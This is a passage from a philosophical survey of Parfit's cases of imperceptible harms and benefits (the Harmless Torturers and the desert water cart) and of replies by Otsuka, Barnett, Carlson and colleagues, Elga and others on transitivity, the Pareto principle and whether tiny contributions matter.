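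Petersson also doubts that the pair of shots harms the victim by Parfit's own test, C6, which depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the two men had not both fired, perhaps one still would have, and the victim would have died anyway. Parfit can answer that he defines group harm separately, by asking what would have happened if *all* the members had acted differently. Petersson objects that nothing in C6 justifies that comparison.

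As for the alleged inconsistency, Petersson points out that joining the rescuers could count for something without counting as much as a full share of the lives saved. Parfit could therefore reject the Share-of-the-Total View even if he thought participation mattered.

It is less clear why a tendency should matter morally when it makes no difference to what happens. Petersson finds the idea plausible but does not fully defend it. He allows that other considerations can outweigh a tendency. If X's shot also saved someone else's life, X would do the right thing, though the tendency to kill would still count against the shot.

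The full cart poses a problem for Parfit. Some of the latecomer's water may reach the men, and his pint is as closely connected to their relief as anyone else's. If that connection is enough to give him a reason, the latecomer has some reason to pour, but Parfit says he has none.

The idea of a tendency also fits the case of the bullets better than the case of the pints, because either bullet could have killed the man by itself, whereas once a hundred pints are in the cart, no further pint could bring noticeable relief by itself. For imperceptible effects, Petersson therefore requires only that the act contribute causally to a perceptible harm. He prefers the single-act explanation of why each Harmless Torturer acts wrongly. He sees no reason to deny that a change is harmful just because the victim cannot perceive it, if it brings the victim closer to the point of feeling pain.

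## Otsuka's paradox of group beneficence

Parfit offered the group explanation partly to people who believe that every benefit is noticeable. In *The paradox of group beneficence*, Otsuka (1991) argues that these people cannot use it. Otsuka accepts their belief for the argument and adds that someone who keeps his pint out of the cart could do some good with it elsewhere.

Suppose that each giver who doesn't pour can use his pint to rinse the dust from a traveller's eyes, and that there is a different traveller for each giver. This is a small benefit, but the traveller feels it. The argument, as Cullity summarises it, then has three steps:

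1. *With 999 pints in the cart, the givers do more good than with a thousand.* Each man drinks a thousandth of a pint less and cannot feel the difference. If every benefit is noticeable, he is no worse off, and one traveller is better off.
2. *The same holds at each lower number.* The givers do more good with 998 pints in the cart than with 999, more with 997 than with 998, and so on. In the end nobody pours, a thousand travellers have clean eyes and the men in the desert have nothing to drink.
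3. *With a thousand pints in the cart, the givers do more good than with none.* A thousand people benefit either way, and relief from intense thirst is a far greater benefit than clean eyes.

These comparisons form a loop. A full cart is less beneficial than one with 999 pints, which is less beneficial than one with 998, and so on down to an empty cart, which is less beneficial than a full one. If "less beneficial than" is transitive, a full cart is less beneficial than itself. The same is true of a cart with any other number of pints, since we can start anywhere on the loop. Otsuka concludes that Parfit's defence of his view implies either that each outcome is less beneficial than itself, which is absurd, or that "less beneficial than" is not transitive.

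In Parfit's version of the case, a man with nothing to drink might notice his first thousandth of a pint, so the second step cannot continue until the cart is empty. But the givers can withdraw pints one at a time until a hundred are left, and no man will notice any single withdrawal. By then nine hundred travellers have clean eyes and each man in the desert has lost nine-tenths of his water. A full cart plainly does more good than that, so the loop is complete with a hundred pints still in the cart.

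Because of the travellers, a full cart does less good than one with 999 pints. Without them, the two carts would do equal good, and a defender of Parfit could say that a full cart is at least tied for best.

Barnett shows that the problem can arise without any outsiders. Suppose there are only 500 pints for the thousand men, each man can have at most one pint, and somebody has divided the water in the way that relieves the most suffering. If a thousandth of a pint can't matter, we can take that much from every man who has any water. At least 500 men have some, so this yields at least half a pint, which we can give to a man who would benefit from more. He is better off and nobody is worse off, so the original division was not the best. Barnett allows that someone who thinks of suffering as imprecise could avoid this contradiction by denying that there is a best division.

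That escape isn't possible under Parfit's C10, which applies only if the givers would benefit people most by all pouring. On the loop, no number of pints does the most good. Applying C10 to a smaller group doesn't help, because six hundred givers would do more good if one of them left to help a traveller, and the remaining 599 would do more good if another left. C10 therefore never requires anyone to pour.

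### A group that is always too large

C13 releases the latecomer at the full cart because his group would be too large, meaning it would do as much good with one member fewer. Otsuka points out that if there are no unnoticeable benefits, every contributor should believe that his joining would make the group too large. Someone arriving with the 501st pint can reason that no man would feel the loss of one pint out of 501, so C13 gives him no reason to pour. Every giver after the first hundred can reason the same way, so C13 excuses nine hundred people instead of one.

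This objection does not depend on the travellers. It would apply even if the givers had nothing else to do with their water.

We could try to repair C13 by measuring the water instead of the benefit. A group would then be too large only if some of its water overflowed. This gives the verdicts Parfit wanted, because the thousandth pint reaches the men and the 1,001st overflows. But if every benefit is noticeable, neither pint benefits anyone, so we would still need some reason to care where the water goes. Cullity finds one in fairness, because a person who holds back relies on other people's willingness to fill the cart, but not on anyone's willingness to make it overflow.

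### Giving up transitivity

Some philosophers think that relations such as "better than" may not be transitive. Larry Temkin makes the best-known case for this in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, identifies two core claims in the book. One is that the goodness of a distribution is sometimes "essentially comparative", meaning that it depends on the alternatives we compare it with. The other is that our intuitions about many cases conflict with the transitivity of "all things considered better than" and give us reason to doubt it.

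A review of *Rethinking the Good* illustrates one of these conflicts with cancer patients. In one outcome, many people go into remission. In another, fewer people recover from a slightly more serious form of the disease. The first outcome seems better if the benefits are close enough in size and the first group is large enough. But repeating this trade many times leads to an outcome in which an enormous number of people each receive a trivial benefit, and many of us would judge that worse than the outcome we started with.

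If goodness is essentially comparative, the loop of water carts involves no contradiction. The missing pint counts for nothing when we compare 999 pints with a thousand, but the extra water counts for a lot when we compare 999 with a hundred. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that transitivity can fail even if values do not change with context, as long as they have several dimensions that combine non-additively. We could model the cart this way by scoring each outcome separately for thirst relieved and eyes rinsed, and ignoring any difference in thirst too small to feel. Each outcome would then keep the same scores in every comparison, but the comparisons would still form a loop.

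These accounts show how someone could accept the loop, but they do not solve the problem with C10, because it still requires an outcome in which people benefit most. Denying transitivity is more useful to the sceptic, whose argument compares only two outcomes at a time. Whenever a single giver considers withdrawing his pint, withdrawing it comes out better than giving it.

But the sceptic also wanted to say that anyone who could decide for all the givers should have them pour. Suppose she can choose any number of pints from a hundred to a thousand. She could do more good with one pint fewer if she chooses any number above a hundred, and more good with a thousand if she chooses a hundred. The sceptic can tell her to prefer a full cart to a nearly empty one, but cannot tell her how many givers to send.

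Shelly Kagan, in *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), agrees with Temkin that transitivity conflicts with other judgements many of us hold, but he does not think the examples give us reason to deny it, except for one involving infinity. The water cart provides an even weaker reason. In the cancer case, we reach the paradox partly because we are reluctant to let trivial benefits to a vast number of people outweigh large benefits to a few. In the third step of Otsuka's argument, a thousand people benefit on each side, so preferring the full cart does not depend on that reluctance. The loop depends on the claim that a man who loses a drop is no worse off, and that claim is easier to give up than transitivity.

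Another possibility is to reject the *Pareto principle*, that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Each withdrawal relies on this principle. *Significance of tiny contributions*, a reply to Barnett, suggests that people who think one drop cannot matter could reject it, and might then say that a thousand men who each lose a drop are worse off together although none is worse off individually. The paper argues that this would not save their view, because another convincing argument against it does not use the principle. It also argues that the idea behind Barnett's argument supports the transitivity of equal suffering.

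### Changing what the group must achieve

Parfit could weaken C10 by dropping the reference to the greatest benefit and requiring only that the givers do more good if they all pour than if none does. Givers who fill the cart meet this condition, whatever we think about single drops. But so does a group of 1,001 givers that includes a latecomer whose pint will run down the drain. On the miners' platform, five people also do more good than none, so the fifth would have to stay even if he could save ten lives elsewhere. Parfit could use C13 to release the fifth person and the latecomer, but if every benefit is noticeable, C13 also releases the nine hundred givers whom C10 was supposed to bind.

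Cullity avoids the loop by comparing two types of collective action, helping the men by pooling water and not doing so. Pooling is better, even if there is no best number of contributors. Someone might object that each person ought to leave, because the group could always do better if one more person left to do some noticeable good. Cullity replies that he never assumes a group must switch whenever a better collective action is available. If the comparisons form a loop, that assumption is doubtful, and the sceptic cannot rely on it either.

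This answers the objection, but it raises a question about how finely we should distinguish types of action. "Everyone pours except one" is also something the group could do, and if every benefit is noticeable, it does more good than having everyone pour. A practical reason to set this option aside is that nothing in the case picks out who the exception should be. If each giver follows the rule "pour unless you can do noticeable good elsewhere", they will all rinse travellers' eyes and the men will get no water. This helps to explain why a group might adopt the simpler policy of pooling, but it does not show that any particular giver does good by following it. Cullity does not claim that they do, and instead argues that fairness requires individuals to contribute.

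### How full the cart should be

Otsuka rejects the assumption that every benefit is noticeable. If a man can be slightly worse off without noticing, withdrawing a pint leaves the thousand men worse off, and we have to weigh their loss against the traveller's gain. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, approach such puzzles through Quinn's self-torturer. Barnett counts them and Otsuka among those who argue that even very small contributions always have some chance of making a relevant difference.

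Accepting that imperceptible benefits exist does not mean that everyone should pour. Cullity reports Otsuka's result that a giver should help fill the first half of the cart but not the second. This assumes that the value of additional water to a man falls linearly as he gets more, and that each giver could instead give his whole pint to someone as badly off as the men the cart serves.

To derive this, let water be worth m per pint to a man who has had none, and let that value fall steadily to zero by the time he has had a whole pint. If k pints are already in the cart, each man will get k/1000 of a pint, and more water is worth m(1 − k/1000) per pint to him. A new pint gives each of the thousand men a thousandth of a pint, so its total value is about m(1 − k/1000).

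Suppose the giver takes his pint to an equally thirsty man whom the cart won't reach. The first drop is worth m per pint to this man and the last is worth nothing, so the whole pint is worth the average, m/2. The pint does more good in the cart if k is below 500, equal good in either place if k is 500, and more good with the man if k is above 500.

The givers should divide their water between the two uses because that produces the greater total benefit. If they all pour, a thousand men receive a pint each, worth 500m in total. If they all give their pints to men outside, a thousand other men receive a pint each, also worth 500m. But if half pour and half give to men outside, the men served by the cart get half a pint each, worth 375m, and 500 men outside get a pint each, worth 250m, for a total of 625m. Water does the most good for people who have had the least, and this plan reaches fifteen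 hundred people instead of a thousand.

If the outside use is worth less, more of the water should go into the cart. If v is the value of the outside use, a giver should pour as long as m(1 − k/1000) is greater than v, that is, until the cart holds 1000(1 − v/m) pints.

| Value of a pint used outside | Pints that should go into the cart | Total value at that number | Total if everyone pours | Total if no one pours |
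|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| m/2 | 500 | 625m | 500m | 500m |
| m/4 | 750 | 531.25m | 500m | 250m |
| m/10 | 900 | 505m | 500m | 100m |
| 0 | 1,000 | 500m | 500m | 0 |

Suppose that rinsing a traveller's eyes is worth m/10. Starting from a full cart, the first hundred withdrawals increase the total, as the paradox says. Every later withdrawal takes more from the men than it gives to the traveller. The best number of pints is now 900, and the loop disappears.

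The outside use may be worth less because some of the water is lost on the way. In what Parfit (1981) called the Donor's Paradox, much of the water evaporates if people carry their pints into the desert separately, but none evaporates from the cart. If a giver would lose half his pint on the way to a man outside, the half that arrives is worth 3m/8, three-quarters of the value of a whole pint, because a man's first half-pint does him more good than his second. The givers should then put 625 pints into the cart.

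The half-full cart example depends on the diminishing value of water as well as on imperceptible benefits. In his 1988 draft, Parfit accepts imperceptible benefits but assumes that each drop relieves a man's thirst by the same amount, however much he has already drunk. On that assumption, a pint added to the cart does as much good as a pint given to a man outside, until the cart is full. If any water would evaporate on the way to a man outside, every pint should go into the cart.

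The calculation also assumes that a giver knows how much water the cart holds. If he thinks every number of pints from zero to 999 is equally likely, the expected value of pouring is exactly m/2, the same as giving a whole pint to a man outside. The calculation also counts only the total benefit. When the givers stop at 500 pints, the men who rely on the cart get half as much as equally thirsty men outside. Someone who cares about fair shares might accept a smaller total to reduce that difference.

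Cullity objects that Otsuka's defence is limited because it has to deny that we are required to fill the cart. But it has to deny this only if there is a better use for the water. The thousandth pint is worth m/2000, a thousandth of what it would be worth to a parched man outside, so almost any other use would be better. If there is no other use, adding it to the cart still does some good. Cullity's other objection is harder to answer. In many real aid funds, a single donation may have no effect on the people the fund helps, not even an imperceptible one. Otsuka's calculation would then give the donor no reason to contribute.

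Once drops count, Parfit's principles work again. If the water has no other use, the givers benefit people most by all pouring, as C10 requires, and only the 1,001st pint makes the group too large under C13. But the principles are then unnecessary, because each giver can decide what to do by considering the effect of his own pint. Parfit had already reached a similar conclusion in 1988. He thought that we must define the group whose members relieve the men to include only those whose acts have real but imperceptible effects. The group explanation then depends on the single-act explanation.

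Otsuka seems to go further, claiming that if each individual maximises the difference he makes, humanity as a whole must produce the greatest possible benefit. Regan (2000), in *Perceiving Imperceptible Harms*, quotes this claim and calls it mistaken if it means that such individuals cannot fall short collectively. They do not disagree about small effects, since Regan too rejects the idea that a series of changes can make things worse when no single change affects their value, which he calls the "ex nihilo" claim.

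The difficulty appears if we reverse the assumption about water. Suppose its value to a man rises from zero to m per pint as he drinks, because small amounts hardly help. A whole pint is still worth m/2. Suppose also that the outside use is worth m/4. If a giver expects nobody else to pour, he does better to use his pint outside, because it would do almost no good in the cart. If all the givers expect this, each makes the greatest difference he can, given what the others do, but together they produce 250m when they could have produced 500m by all pouring.

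In a 1988 draft, Parfit represents such choices on a map where higher ground means a better outcome. If water becomes less valuable to the men as they drink more, the map has a single peak, and the givers can reach it by each making things better individually. If water becomes more valuable as they drink more, an empty cart is a lower peak, and a giver who adds water when no one else does makes things worse. Parfit thought that people who wanted the best outcome could usually still reach it in such cases, because each could predict that the others would aim for it too.

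## The view that unnoticeable effects are real and add up

In 1984 Parfit called it a mistake to ignore the effects of what people do together. Four years later, in the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, he wrote, "I now believe that the mistake was mine," because we never need to appeal to those effects. On his new view, a giver should pour his pint because his own pint does the men some good, even though none of them can feel it.

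Parfit is defending *act consequentialism*, the theory that an act is right if no other act available to the agent would have had a better outcome. The theory applies to single acts, so he has to show that it can deal with cases such as that of the two gunmen without appealing to groups. He begins with two senses of "right". An act is *objectively* right if it is what the agent ought to do given all the relevant facts, and *subjectively* right if it is what he ought to do given what he has reason to believe. Suppose ten miners are equally likely to be in either of two flooding shafts. Closing one gate would save all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and closing another would do the reverse. Closing a third gate would save nine wherever they are. We ought to close the third gate, although we can be sure that closing one of the others would save one more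 man. Parfit thinks the subjective sense should guide our decisions and our blame.

Neither gunman shortened the victim's life, so Parfit now accepts that neither acted wrongly in the objective sense, though together they did. Whether we should blame them depends on what they had reason to believe. If neither knew that the other was about to shoot, each had reason to think he was killing a man, and we could justly punish each as a murderer. If they agreed beforehand, each one's agreement made the other more likely to shoot. The case is awkward for Parfit if they had no agreement and each was certain that the other would fire. An act consequentialist then has no objection to the effects of either shot, so Parfit can only ask about the men's motives, whereas C7 would have let him condemn them both.

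He has less trouble with coordination problems. Two rescuers who cannot communicate have three places to meet. They will save nine people if both go to the first, ten if both go to the second or both go to the third, and nobody if they go to different places. Each can see that the first place stands out as the only one where they would save nine, and can go there expecting the other to do the same, without needing a principle about what the pair ought to do.

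Parfit adds that we cannot work out how strong a member's reason is from the group explanation alone. As with the miners, shares of the total benefit can mislead, so we have to return to the effect of a single act, the marginal effect.

### The torturer's nephew

In 1984, Parfit appealed to groups partly because many people would excuse a lone torturer who adds to pain from natural causes. In the draft, he replaces this Single Torturer with a torturer's innocent nephew, who has no professional guilt. The nephew is visiting on a day when the torturers are on holiday, and his uncle offers him a turn on the machine. If he presses the button, he will increase each victim's painful stimulus by the usual imperceptible amount.

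The nephew sees that the machines are already half primed, as they are on a working day when half the torturers have pressed their buttons. His uncle tells him not to worry, because lightning caused a short circuit. The nephew is acting alone if this is true, and adding to what other people have done if it is a lie. The victims' pain is the same either way, and Parfit thinks the objection to pressing the button is the same too. He concludes that the nephew would act wrongly by pressing it. Similarly, a giver may find water already in the cart, which could have come from other givers or from a gutter overhead. Parfit does not see how the source could affect whether the giver should add his pint.

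McMahan reports that Parfit had already begun to change his mind in a later printing of *Reasons and Persons*. There Parfit says he prefers to explain both cases by the effects of single acts, though he still recommends the group explanation as less controversial. McMahan shares Parfit's doubts about the importance of acting together. In one of McMahan's cases, a man adds his own tiny shocks to those of 999 torturers who do not know he exists. In another, a thousand people each press a button, hoping that others are doing so but not knowing whether anyone else can. It is hard to say that any of these people collaborate, but McMahan thinks they act just as wrongly as the Harmless Torturers.

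Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, has the opposite intuition. If 999 torturers have already pressed their buttons and the presses can't be undone, he thinks the thousandth does nothing wrong by pressing his. He says the same of a man on a dyke who tips a pint of water into a flood that is certain to cause a catastrophe downstream. He thinks it matters whether the rest of the harm is already fixed or still depends on other people's choices.

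The flood is a poor guide to the torturers because a pint is a vanishingly small part of it. Even the pint's total effect on everyone downstream is close to nothing, so Parfit could agree that pouring it is harmless. The last torturer, by contrast, adds a thousandth of the agony of a thousand people. Spiekermann's reasoning also has an unwelcome implication in the desert. If the last giver finds 999 pints in the cart and knows that nobody else is coming, the rest of the benefit is fixed, so on this reasoning he has no reason to add his pint, even though the cart has room for it.

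### Pairs with the same total

If it does not matter where the rest of the pain comes from, or how thinly a person spreads his own addition, then the Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as they did in the Bad Old Days. This is the equivalence of Glover Pairs, which Parfit admits is not the natural view. He explains our resistance to it partly by our ideas about blame. Killing civilians with a bayonet may take more brutality than knowingly bombing them from above the clouds, so the soldier shows a worse character than the bomber, but his act is no worse. Likewise, some recent recruits to the torturers might have refused their orders under the old system.

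We also resist this view because we like to see our effects. In Parfit's example, a donor may prefer a scheme that assigns him a child, because he will make a significant difference to at least one person. But the scheme spends more on administration than Oxfam does, so he will do less good. The same preference can weaken our sense of responsibility. Someone shipwrecked with a stranger's child would strongly feel a duty to help. When many people could help any of many children, nobody is uniquely responsible for any one of them, and the feeling weakens, though Parfit thinks the reason to help is just as strong.

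Parfit's remedy is to imagine, when an act has tiny effects on many people, that the whole effect falls on one person. A driver with a broken exhaust purifier should ask whether he would impose all of that pollution on a single neighbour. Parfit also allows that it may help the driver to remember that he belongs to a group that does great harm. This thought could serve as what the philosopher C. D. Broad called a moral microscope, although it is not what makes the driver's act wrong.

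### How thirst can ease unnoticed

None of this will persuade someone who thinks a benefit must be felt to count as one. In the 1988 draft, Parfit says only that he believes pain can become imperceptibly worse. In *Perceiving Imperceptible Harms*, Regan tries to explain how someone could mind his pain slightly less without noticing any difference.

Indiscriminability is not transitive, which helps the sceptic but also gives us a way to detect differences that a direct comparison misses. Suppose a man cannot tell his thirst with 300 pints in the cart from his thirst with 301. He can tell his thirst with 281 pints from his thirst with 301, but not from his thirst with 300. If his thirst felt exactly the same with 300 pints as with 301, it would be hard to explain why he can tell 281 from 301 but not from 300.

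This is a problem for the sceptic's phrase "could tell apart". If it covers only direct comparison between two states, she needs to explain why two thirsts that pass as the same in that comparison are equally bad, even when comparing each with a third reveals a difference. If it also covers comparisons with third states, she can no longer infer from Parfit's description that one more pint never makes a difference the man could detect.

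In reality, a man might distinguish 301 from 281 on one occasion and fail on the next. Psychologists describe such judgements with *signal detection theory*, in which a stimulus produces an internal reading that varies at random around an average. Sensitivity to the difference between two stimuli, written d′, is the distance between their average readings divided by the standard deviation of the readings. If d′ is zero, the observer can only guess.

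Suppose that one more pint in the cart shifts the average reading of a man's thirst by a twentieth of a standard deviation, so that d′ = 0.05. We let him experience both states in random order and ask in which one he was less thirsty. He answers correctly when the difference between the two readings has the right sign. That difference has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability of a correct answer is Φ(0.05/√2) ≈ 0.514, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, compared with 0.5 if he guessed.

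The man would surely say that he could not tell the two states apart, and a hundred trials would not prove him wrong. We would expect him to give about 51 correct answers, but a guesser would often do as well, since the standard deviation of a guesser's score is five. In 10,000 trials, we would expect about 5,141 correct answers from the man and 5,000 from a guesser, whose score would have a standard deviation of 50. A test at the usual 5 per cent level would then detect the man's sensitivity about four times in five. If the thousand men were alike, ten trials with each would provide the 10,000 results.

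If sensitivity increases in proportion to the amount of water, larger differences quickly become easier to detect:

| Extra pints in the cart | d′ | Correct choices | Trials needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.05 | 51.4% | about 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 57.0% | about 400 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 76.0% | about 30 |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the sensitivity of Parfit's wounded men. If d′ for one pint were ten times smaller, we would need a hundred times as many trials, about a million. The sceptic might therefore stipulate that d′ is exactly zero for each additional pint. But if each state has a fixed average reading, neighbouring averages are then all equal, so the average with a thousand pints is the same as with a hundred. In this model, steps that each have no effect cannot add up to relief.

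She can reject the assumption that each state has a fixed average. Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore, whom Spiekermann quotes, suggest that how a current feels may depend on the current the victim felt just before. Two similar settings might then feel the same when one follows the other, but different when each follows a much weaker current. Voorhoeve and Binmore conclude that we should compare widely separated settings many times and record how often the victim gives each report. Spiekermann traces a probabilistic argument of this kind back to Arntzenius and McCarthy.

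Spiekermann doubts that this helps with harm to others. Quinn's self-torturer has good reason to correct his judgements, because otherwise he will ruin his own life. It is less clear why a torturer's victim should have to correct hers. But if the frequencies are evidence of how much she suffers, the torturer can take them into account himself, without asking her to correct anything.

The more serious doubt is whether above-chance scores are evidence that each drop changes how thirst feels. A man who scores 51.4 per cent must be responding to something, but it could be a bodily cue that tips his guess without changing how his thirst feels. Spiekermann gives the example of a lump of butter cut in two. The halves feel equally heavy, but nobody infers that they weigh the same, because a good enough scale would show a difference. However, weight does not depend on how anything feels, and the sceptic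 thinks that thirst does. The statistical argument shows that failing to notice a difference in one comparison is weak evidence that there is none, but not that every drop changes what a man feels.

### Barnett's staircase

Barnett argues against the sceptic without relying on what anyone can perceive. He rejects a claim he calls No Small Improvement, that one drop of water more or less cannot make a person's suffering better or worse. He imagines a thousand thirsty travellers on a staircase, one on each step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the one on the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint on the thousandth. Before anyone drinks, the traveller at the bottom suggests that she move to the top while everyone else moves down one step.

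She would gain almost a pint, and each of the others would lose one drop. If a drop cannot matter, she suffers much less and nobody suffers more, so the move reduces total suffering. But each step still has one traveller and the same amount of water as before. If the travellers are all alike, it is hard to believe that changing places has made things better. Someone who thinks a nearly empty canteen is a special case can start the staircase at a hundred drops.

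In *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021) show that the problem is worse than Barnett claims. Their example involves three people and assumes, for simplicity, that one drop makes no difference to a person's suffering but two drops do.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alice | 3 drops | 2 drops | 1 drop |
| Bob | 2 drops | 1 drop | 3 drops |
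| Carla | 1 drop | 3 drops | 2 drops |

From the first outcome to the second, Carla gains two drops while Alice and Bob lose one each. Carla suffers less and the others suffer the same, so the second outcome contains less suffering. Likewise, the third contains less than the second, because Bob gains two drops. But the first contains less than the third, because Alice gains two. "Contains less suffering than" would then fail to be transitive, although the outcomes differ only in who gets which canteen.

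The same table works for any three amounts of water, not only 3, 2 and 1, if a person suffers equally with the first and second, and equally with the second and third, but less with the first than with the third. Carlson and colleagues conclude that equal suffering must be transitive, given the Pareto principle and the transitivity of "contains less suffering than". Their result is stronger than Barnett's and implies that whenever a larger amount of water leaves a man suffering less than a smaller amount does, some single drop between the two must reduce his suffering. If a hundred drops relieve him slightly, for example, at least one of them must reduce his suffering.

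A defender of No Small Improvement could say that a man's suffering with one more drop of water is neither less than, greater than, nor equal to his suffering without it, because the two can't be compared. Carlson and colleagues find this implausible, since when two things can't be compared, it is usually because they differ in several respects, and here the only difference is that drop.

She could instead reject the Pareto principle by arguing that a group can suffer more even if no member does. Carlson and colleagues offer an analogy to support this reply. A committee may be confused because its members hold conflicting beliefs, and it may become more confused when one member becomes more certain of her own, even though no member is more confused than before. If suffering works the same way, a giver may have a reason to pour in his pint, because it could reduce the suffering of the thousand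 men as a group without reducing any one man's suffering.

To answer it, they imagine only two sufferers, Dee and Ed, and suppose a hundred drops is the smallest amount that can affect anyone's suffering.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dee | 500 drops | 600 drops | 501 drops |
| Ed | 500 drops | 401 drops | 501 drops |

In the second outcome, Dee has a hundred more drops than in the first and suffers less, while Ed has only 99 fewer and suffers the same, so there is less suffering overall. From the second outcome to the third, Ed gains a hundred drops and Dee loses 99, so suffering falls again. By transitivity, the third outcome contains less suffering than the first. But the only difference between them is that Dee and Ed each have one more drop. If it takes a hundred drops to relieve anyone, two drops shared between two people cannot reduce their combined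 suffering. The argument still uses a version of the Pareto principle, but only for a case where one of two people suffers less and the other suffers the same, and the principle is hard to reject there.

The limit of a hundred drops need not be exact. Suppose that fewer than 90 drops never relieve anyone, more than 110 always do, and there is no fact of the matter about whether amounts in between do. Carlson and colleagues can then give Dee 611 drops and Ed 411 in the second outcome, and 522 each in the third. Each gain is 111 drops and each loss is 89, so the same reasoning applies.

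In his 2022 reply to Barnett, which Elga cites for its challenge to the Pareto principle, Martin Montminy gives vagueness a larger role. He rejects both Barnett's conclusion and No Small Improvement, holding that in a range of cases it is indeterminate whether a drop makes any difference. If it is indeterminate whether each traveller who moves down a step suffers more, we cannot say that nobody does, and the puzzle about the staircase does not arise. Montminy's view therefore guarantees neither that keeping back a pint leaves nobody worse off, as the sceptic wanted, nor that giving it will help.

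Barnett concludes that if a giver keeps his pint, the travellers will suffer more. Carlson and colleagues point out that this does not follow. Only one drop in the series has to make a difference to refute No Small Improvement. Even if equal suffering is transitive, there may be long runs of drops that leave a man's suffering exactly the same. If a giver's pint falls within such a run for all thousand men, it relieves nobody. We would need to know something about how thirst works before we could say that each pint helps.

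### Elga's lottery

The staircase compares what happens to many people. In Elga's argument, the possible results of a lottery take the place of the people, so he needs only one victim and no principle about the suffering of groups. A discomfort machine with four levels, from 0 to 3, is enough to show how it works. Level 0 causes no discomfort and level 3 is horrible, and we suppose for the sake of the example that the victim cannot distinguish neighbouring levels. Elga attacks the combination of two claims on which the no-difference argument relies:

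- *No Threshold.* No level is worse for the victim than the level just below it.
- *Permissible.* Suppose you can either do something or not, and only one person's well-being is at stake. If, however things turn out, that person is no worse off if you do it than if you don't, you may do it.

Now imagine you must choose between two ways of setting the machine, and the level will depend on which of three equally likely balls comes out of an urn.

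| Ball | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red | Level 1 | Level 0 |
| White | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| Blue | Level 3 | Level 2 |

Whichever ball comes out, A puts the machine one level higher than B. If No Threshold is true, the victim is therefore no worse off with A in any of the three cases, and by Permissible you may choose A. Elga needs three further premises to show that something has gone wrong:

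- *Harm.* If you may subject someone to one prospect rather than another, the first is not worse for her than the second.
- *Worsen.* A prospect becomes worse if we replace a chance of one outcome with an equal chance of a much worse outcome and leave all the other chances as they were.
- *Endpoints.* The highest level is much worse than the lowest.

Harm implies that A is not worse for the victim than B. Both settings give her a one-in-three chance of level 1 and a one-in-three chance of level 2. In the remaining third, A gives her level 3 and B gives her level 0, so Endpoints and Worsen imply that A is worse than B. Assuming both No Threshold and Permissible therefore leads to a contradiction, so at least one of them is false. With a thousand levels above zero, the argument is the same except that the urn holds a thousand balls.

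Endpoints is stipulated in the story, and Harm is hard to dispute when nobody has made promises or has special obligations to the victim. Elga supports Worsen with the example of a lottery ticket that offers a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars. Nobody should exchange it for a ticket that instead offers the same chance of a year's extreme discomfort, whatever other prizes the two tickets share. This seems right even if we cannot compare some of those other prizes with one another.

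The sceptic's best reply is that we should compare the settings ball by ball, as she compares the men's thirst with and without a particular pint. But a third setting, with level 1 on red, level 2 on white and level 0 on blue, offers exactly the same chances as B with the colours rearranged. Setting A matches this third setting on red and white and is much worse on blue, so A is clearly worse. To say that A is worse than the third setting but not worse than B, the sceptic has to claim that the victim should care which colour of ball brings her each level of pain.

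Elga's result is narrower than Barnett's conclusion because it leaves open which of the two claims to give up. One could keep No Threshold and conclude that an act may be wrong although it is guaranteed not to make anyone worse off, or keep Permissible and accept that a higher level is sometimes worse than the one below it. We cannot learn from the argument where this happens, and Elga notes that on some theories of vagueness we could not truly say of any particular step that it makes things worse. So he refutes one defence of the sceptic's conclusion without showing that a giver must pour.

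### Whether small benefits amount to a large one

Even if each drop does relieve each man slightly, a thousand such reliefs may not be worth much. Many of us would end one person's great suffering rather than spare any number of people a mild discomfort. On that view, giving a thousand men a thousandth of a pint each might count for far less than giving one man a pint.

Parfit replies in a footnote that this objection is often about distribution. We may prefer an outcome with a greater total burden if people share it more fairly. But the two cases in a Glover Pair can end with the same distribution. Whether the givers fill the cart or each carry a pint to a different man, every man drinks a pint, and nobody has to bear a large burden for the sake of small benefits to others.

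In a similar comparison, Barnett adds an extra traveller to the staircase, along with a step that has an empty canteen, and imagines that we must choose between two arrangements. In the first, the travellers stand in alphabetical order from Aaron at the top to Zoe at the bottom. In the second, Zoe moves to the top and everyone else moves down a step. If a concentrated benefit matters more than a dispersed one of the same size, we ought to choose the second, because it gives Zoe a pint and takes one drop from each of the others. Yet both arrangements distribute the water in the same pattern and differ only in who stands on which step.

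Voorhoeve has a principle that would support helping Zoe. As Barnett explains it, a weaker claim counts against a stronger one only if a person could permissibly satisfy his own weaker claim rather than someone else's stronger one. Nobody may take one drop for himself if that deprives another person of a pint, so the others' claims don't count against Zoe's, however many there are. Barnett mentions the difficulty that moving Zoe to the top would no longer be the better choice if we could choose any arrangement of the travellers. He leaves open whether concentrated help is more important than dispersed help.

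Another gap in Parfit's footnote is that it compares the outcomes when everyone contributes, while the sceptic asks about one person who does not. If each giver is supposed to carry his pint to a particular man and one giver stays at home, that man gets nothing and the others each get a full pint. If the givers instead pool their water in the cart and one keeps his pint back, every man gets 999 thousandths of a pint. The same amount of water is missing in both cases, but the distributions are different. A person who gives priority to the worst off can therefore think it worse to desert one man than to keep a pint out of the cart, while accepting that the two ways of helping are equally good when everyone helps.

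McMahan's work on self-defence provides a test of this view, because it weighs small harms to many people against a death. He makes each shock just perceptible, so nobody can object that it does no harm. He assumes that a bystander may kill one of the torturers from the Bad Old Days if that is the only way to save his victim from eight hours of agony. But in his view she may not kill one Harmless Torturer if the other 999 will press their buttons anyway. She would prevent the same total pain in both cases, but in the second each victim would still be in agony, spared only one barely perceptible pain.

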